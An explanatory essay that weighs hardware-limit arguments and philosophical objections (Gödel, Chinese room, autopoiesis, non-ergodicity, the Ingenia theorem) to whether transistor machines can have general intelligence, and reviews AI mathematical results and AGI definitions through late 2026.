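Shrinking transistors improves arithmetic faster than it improves data movement, and larger memories are slower because they lie further from the processor. Dettmers thinks AI chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then they have improved through one-time changes, such as moving from 16-bit numbers to eight-bit and then four-bit ones. He expects improvements in how chips are connected to run out in 2026 or 2027. He argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing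 resources. Better chips used to supply this growth, so without them AI developers would have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises him as saying that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu adds that existing models were trained on older chips, so they do not yet show what the newest clusters can do.

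Fu's 20 per cent figure leaves room for at most a fivefold gain, which developers could make only once. Effective training computation has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, so a fivefold gain equals about eight months of growth. Better use of existing chips would therefore delay but not remove the limit Dettmers describes.

Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, partly supports Dettmers's argument. By Nvidia's figures, it performs about five times as many four-bit operations a second as the previous generation but reads its memory only 2.8 times as fast, so the imbalance between arithmetic and data movement is growing, as he said. Still, 2.8 times is a large improvement for one generation, and hard to reconcile with his claim that chips would "no longer improve meaningfully". Rubin also uses more power, so its efficiency has improved less than its speed.

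AI has kept improving. The best models could complete much longer software tasks in 2026 than in 2025. Better training methods explain much of the recent progress, which supports Fu's view that software had room to improve. Work by Dettmers's own team also supports this view. In January 2026 he described a coding model with 32 billion weights that could match the larger model that had taught it on one collection of code. Generating the training examples took the equivalent of 19 days on one chip.

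Dettmers's conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes the ability to do physical work. He argues that data for training robots are too expensive to collect, but that would not prevent a machine from matching people at mental tasks, which is what general intelligence means here.

Existing hardware might be enough even if chips stopped improving. One B200 exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing speed needed to match a brain, and a few thousand could store one byte per synapse. Dettmers's argument is mainly about the cost of training ever larger models, which depends on how efficiently they learn. He notes that the energy an animal can get from food limits the size of its brain, and human general intelligence fits within that limit.

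## Whether transistor-based machines can have general intelligence

A chip that matched a brain's computing speed would still fall short of a person if brains did something that no computation can reproduce. The main argument that computation is enough has three premises:

1. Brains are physical systems, and what happens in them produces people's intelligent behaviour.
2. A computer can calculate the physics that matters to this behaviour accurately enough to reproduce it.
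3. Machines made of transistors can carry out any such calculation, given enough time and memory.

If all three are true, some possible transistor machine would learn and solve problems as well as a person does, so it would have general intelligence. The argument gives no method for finding the right program, and the machine might be very slow.

The third premise is the least controversial, because a processor with enough memory can run any program. An ordinary computer can also calculate what a quantum system will do, although the time needed may grow exponentially with the system's size.

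In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger form of the second premise, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computing machine, which for Deutsch meant a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The argument above does not require a perfect simulation. People think well even though their synapses sometimes release no glutamate when a spike arrives, so simulation errors smaller than the brain's own noise should do little harm. Small errors would grow, so a simulated person would soon have different thoughts from the original, but general intelligence does not depend on having particular thoughts.

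Opponents reject different parts of the argument:

- Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used a theorem of logic to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can. The physicist Roger Penrose later inferred that brains must use physics that no computer can calculate, which contradicts the second premise.
- Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, accepts that computers can approximate physical processes, but argues that programs lack a living thing's ability to set its own goals.
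- Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept the first premise and consider the second unproven. They argue that in any case nobody could obtain the necessary mathematical models.
- Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that thinking is a form of computation, but argue that nobody could find the right program by learning from data in a realistic time.

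### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment supports the same conclusion without any claim about the physics of whole brains. Suppose an electronic device receives the same signals as one neuron and sends out the signals that the neuron would, at the same times. A surgeon replaces the neuron with this device. The neighbouring cells receive what they would have received anyway, so the person behaves as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the brain is entirely electronic. If no single replacement changes the person's behaviour, the electronic brain behaves as the original did.

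In 1980, the philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn described a version of the thought experiment in which artificial devices gradually replace a brain's neurons, and Moravec and Chalmers developed others. The thought experiment makes the dispute more specific, because someone who denies that transistor-based machines can have general intelligence has to explain what a neuron does that no device could imitate closely enough.

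The device would have to reproduce not just a neuron's spikes but also how it responds to dopamine and other chemicals and how its synapses change with experience. A brain can tolerate one slightly inaccurate neuron, but perhaps not 86 billion of them, because small errors might add up. The deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to copy a simulated cell might produce too many false spikes for such copies to replace a whole brain, though that is a limit of present copies and not of transistors in general.

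### Understanding and consciousness

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese. He follows a rule book to choose which symbols to send out in response to those he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer running the program would do.

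A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, much as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and follow it in his head, and would still not understand Chinese.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could understand or be conscious, but general intelligence is an ability to learn and perform, so the answer does not decide whether a machine can have it. In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the program answers as well as a person. He also imagined a patient whose consciousness shrinks as chips replace the brain, while the patient's outward behaviour stays the same. Chalmers finds this implausible, because the patient would go on sincerely reporting bright colours and loud sounds while hardly experiencing them, but he agrees that the patient could still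 do the same things.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system F, he constructed a statement G that in effect means "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it would be inconsistent. F is consistent, so it cannot prove G. Since this is what G means, G is true.

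Lucas argues that every machine corresponds to a formal system, because it starts from definite assumptions and follows definite rules. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic therefore has a statement G that it cannot produce, although a person can see that G is true. Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new statement of the same kind. Lucas shows that the same is true of a machine that keeps adding such statements automatically. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and Lucas finds something it cannot do.

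The argument's weak point is its assumption that the machine is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a capable machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To assert G outright, the person must also know that the machine is consistent, and Lucas admits that there is "no absolute proof" of this. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas's paper came out.

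Lucas replied that people are sometimes inconsistent, but only by mistake. A system that contains a contradiction can prove any statement, whereas people correct contradictions when they notice them. But a machine can also make mistakes and correct them. The chip that runs a language model follows exact rules, yet the model sometimes states falsehoods and withdraws them when a user points them out. Its statements are not the theorems of a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to them directly.

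Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that constructing G requires thoroughly understanding the machine's program. If people are machines, their own program may be so complicated that they could never find its G. Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help with this. In a 1962 reply, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, Whiteley described Lucas's argument as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, so people seem to have the same kind of limitation as machines.

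Even if Lucas were right, machines could still have general intelligence. He allowed that engineers might one day build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though not every piece at once, and he called the question the machine cannot answer "niggling". In a retrospect also called *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) said he had meant to show that minds are not Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer. He was arguing about whether minds and machines are the same, not about which problems machines can solve.

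Penrose used a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) to conclude that the brain relies on physical processes that computers cannot calculate. Computers can calculate the predictions of existing quantum theory, so he needed a new theory. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that these processes occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states involved would last at most 10^−13 seconds in a neuron, whereas a spike takes about 10^−3 seconds. Hameroff and colleagues corrected some of his assumptions and arrived at 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, still shorter than a spike. Nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer could not calculate in principle.

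### Goals and an open world

Jaeger's objection comes from biology. Living things are *autopoietic*, meaning they make and maintain themselves. In a cell, metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because the cell keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits, which it does by moving substances through a membrane made of those same proteins and fats. Jaeger argues that a system whose processes depend on each other in this way has a goal of its own, staying alive, whereas an algorithm works towards a target that people give it.

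He adds that a cell has no separate hardware and software. Its DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, whereas a computer's program does not build the processor that runs it. Living things also face what he calls a large world, in which information is scarce and most problems are not clearly defined. An organism must first work out what is relevant. Searching for the relevant features would require a well-defined set of possibilities, but defining that set would require knowing what is relevant. He concludes that no algorithm can solve this problem in general.

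Jaeger defines general intelligence as reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks algorithms can do only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. Including self-set goals in the definition makes his conclusion much easier to reach. An engineer who solves a problem assigned by an employer is still using general intelligence.

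His own example weakens the argument about relevance. Natural selection gave the bacterium mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins without searching through every possible description of its surroundings. Training can give a network similar mechanisms, such as the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found, which pick out the relevant parts of a text, so the network does not need a general solution to the problem of relevance. Chatbots also interpret ambiguous requests every day, though they sometimes get them wrong.

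Jaeger concedes that programs can reproduce the dynamics of self-production, as the mathematician John von Neumann showed with simulated grids of cells. He thinks such a simulation would still be incomplete, partly because the biologist Robert Rosen argued mathematically that any simulation of a living system must be. But he does not show that the missing part would affect the ability to solve problems. Transistors also do not require hardware and software to be separate. The behaviour of Thompson's evolved circuit depended on physical details of the silicon, though the chip did not manufacture itself.

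Others who look to biology for guidance are less pessimistic about machines. Dehghani (2017), in *Design of the Artificial*, argues that general intelligence needs an organisation like that of nervous systems, with many levels that influence one another and adapt to their surroundings by trial and error. But he considers brains "(physical) computational systems" and hopes engineers will imitate them.

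Jaeger's argument is stronger as a point about design than as a point about transistors. People supplied the objective and the data or environment for nearly every system described so far, as he says they must. This is a good reason to doubt that a program will acquire a will to live just by getting larger, but not a good reason to doubt that transistors can support general intelligence.

### Whether anyone could model a mind

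Landgrebe and Smith regard minds as entirely physical. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a mind. Brains and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep evolving, never settle into equilibrium and behave differently in different contexts. They argue that the past behaviour of such systems is a poor guide to the future because the systems are *non-ergodic*, meaning that the average over time in one history can differ from the average across all possible histories.

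They illustrate the term with a gamble by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her money by √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, per round. If many players start with £100 each, their average after 100 rounds is about £13,000 because a few of them become very rich, but the typical player has about 50p.

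They argue that the same problem affects machine learning. Training reduces the average error on past examples, but the usual mathematical guarantees about new examples apply only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones, which they do not in a changing world. Simulating a brain would not help, because it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, as well as a model of the brain's surroundings. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history.

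The gamble does not show that machines cannot cope with non-ergodic situations. It is non-ergodic, yet a line of arithmetic describes it completely, and a program could easily play it well. If a player stakes only a quarter of her money each round, it is multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9 and typically grows by about 0.6 per cent a round, whereas staking all of it typically loses about 5 per cent. The example explains what Landgrebe and Smith mean by non-ergodic, but they acknowledge that it does not generalise to real complex systems.

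Landgrebe and Smith emphasise that people can cope with situations they have not prepared for, and they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to such situations. But a brain has a limited number of neurons and no complete model of the world, so intelligent behaviour cannot require one. Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why a machine needs a complete model when a brain does not. People also have no guarantee that what they have learned will work in new conditions.

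Copying a particular person's brain exactly would require measuring 10^26 particles, but general intelligence does not require such a copy. Natural selection produced brains without equations for them, and training produces neural networks that use methods nobody wrote down. Reproducing only one history would not put a simulation at a disadvantage, because a person also lives through only one.

Landgrebe and Smith make a better point about the universal approximation theorem, which their opponents often use. The theorem proves that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if the layer is large enough. It does not show that training will find the right weights, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function of this kind. The theorem therefore cannot prove that general intelligence is possible, though it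 removes one reason for thinking it impossible.

### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues attack the step from possibility to practice with a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

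Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The situation s is described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in s. Random guessing succeeds at a rate of |B_s|/|B|, and the program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if one of two possible behaviours is right and situations are described in 1,000 bits, a program with a margin of 1/n would be right 50.1 per cent of the time. The method may also fail on most attempts.

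The *Ingenia Theorem* says that even this is intractable, so the time needed grows too fast for any realistic computer as situations become more complicated. The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding between these is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

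1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as human behaviour.
3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. Otherwise it does not.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method. Like other results of this kind, the theorem depends on the assumption that the hardest problems in a large class called NP have no efficient solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

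The more important assumption is in step 2. The proof requires a method that can learn human behaviour to work on any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that such a method need not work on examples that have nothing to do with people. Some of the distributions are like good ciphers, in which a short program produces answers that look random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs have regular patterns of edges and surfaces.

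To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels of ImageNet photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs, although one classified them well in 2012. By the same reasoning, even learning whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey would be intractable.

The theorem implies that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short program can produce. It does not show that human behaviour is impossible to learn. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes a similar point about an older result. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of three threshold units can fit a set of examples is intractable in the worst case. Engineers nevertheless train far larger networks, because the examples they meet in practice are not the worst case.

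Dehghani retells an example from Ashby that shows how much structure can help. Someone has to find the right setting of 1,000 on-off switches. If he learns only whether all the switches are right, the search takes about 10^301 seconds. If he can test them one after another, it takes about 500 seconds, and if he can test them all separately at the same time, it takes about one second.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would need to define human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and give a reason why it is hard to learn. It would also have to account for a learning method's *inductive biases*, the kinds of pattern it finds most easily, since these may suit the problem. Children learn a language partly from examples, and the theorem applies equally to brains and machines. If it ruled out learning this kind of behaviour, it would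 seem to rule out children's learning too, unless inherited biases make their task easier. Engineers can also give networks suitable biases.

Van Rooij and colleagues also set a different goal from general intelligence. They want a program that behaves as people do, with the same habits and mistakes. A machine could fall far short of that goal and still learn new subjects, prove theorems and write good software.

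### What machines had done by December 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI produced in the near future would be a "decoy", whose resemblance to human thought disappears under strict testing. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with new material will show that machines cannot deal with anything absent from their training. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because no solution existed for a model to memorise.

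On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the agents began with a valuable human idea but still had to turn it into a proof.

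In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it builds on.

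The division of labour between AI and humans was clearer when the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and said they had checked, simplified and explained the result.

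Test scores show how quickly this ability developed. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematical problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

Models do less well on some tests of practical work. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition introduced in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's own model had the best score in the company's comparison, at 49.1 per cent. That score alone does not show that the model is worse than human programmers, since maintainers also reject many changes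 that people write. But a proof is either valid or not, while a good software change also has to fit the project's habits and plans, which may not be written down. The weaker results on software therefore give some support to Jaeger's view that poorly defined problems are harder for machines, though not to his view that machines cannot solve them.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that scores can mislead. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, an older software benchmark on which leading models scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests used to check solutions rejected correct ones, which lowers models' scores. Several models could also reproduce the official solution to some problems from memory, which inflates their scores. Leading models scored only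 about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it first appeared, partly because its tasks were harder and partly because the models hadn't seen them before.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests do not prove that machines lack an ability. Memorisation also cannot explain how trained networks have proved statements that nobody had proved before. These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that a trained network can only repeat or slightly rearrange its training data.

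### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

People who agree about what current systems can do still disagree about whether to call them generally intelligent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models qualified because they could handle many subjects and kinds of task, including ones they hadn't been specifically trained for. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026). They rejected definitions that demand perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person would meet them.

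Others use stricter standards. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* tested GPT-5 on ten kinds of mental ability and gave it a little under 60 per cent overall, with zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 was much weaker than the models of late 2026. The AI researcher François Chollet emphasises how efficiently a system learns new skills. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), he thinks researchers should measure machines against "a specifically human-like form of intelligence", which he considers highly specialised.

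In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a still more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, expected it in 2047.

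| Source | What counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence in many subjects and tasks, including unfamiliar ones | Reached by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all the mental tasks that people can do, without perfection | Reached by early 2026 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | The range and skill of a well-educated adult | Not reached by GPT-5 in 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median forecasts of 2047 and 2050 |
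| Jaeger | Seven abilities, including setting one's own goals | Out of reach of current kinds of algorithm |

The forecasts are compatible with the view that general intelligence has arrived. No one is in the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and programmers at once, so a machine could match one person's general ability long before it met the institute's standard. The institute also polled its forecasters in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs.

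Every definition of general intelligence must specify a range of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) bases this on no-free-lunch results, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average across every conceivable problem, so one method can do better than another only on some kinds of problem. Current systems perform well across much of the human range, including on problems that are new to everyone. Their clearest weakness is that their weights normally stay fixed after release, so they cannot build up lasting skill in a job as a new employee does. Some sceptics also require a machine to learn from as few examples as a person needs. Whether today's systems qualify depends mostly on how much importance one gives to such learning.

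The exact date matters less for the question of material. These systems run on ordinary transistor chips, so transistors can support everything they can do, whatever philosophers conclude about Gödel's theorem or autopoiesis. Some essential ability may still prove impossible on such chips, but critics who argue for a permanent limit have not convincingly identified one, and several abilities that critics thought out of reach are now routine.

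The same systems do not provide comparable evidence that design is unnecessary, because people chose their objectives and training data. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Clay Mathematics Institute had also specified in 2000 what would count as a solution.
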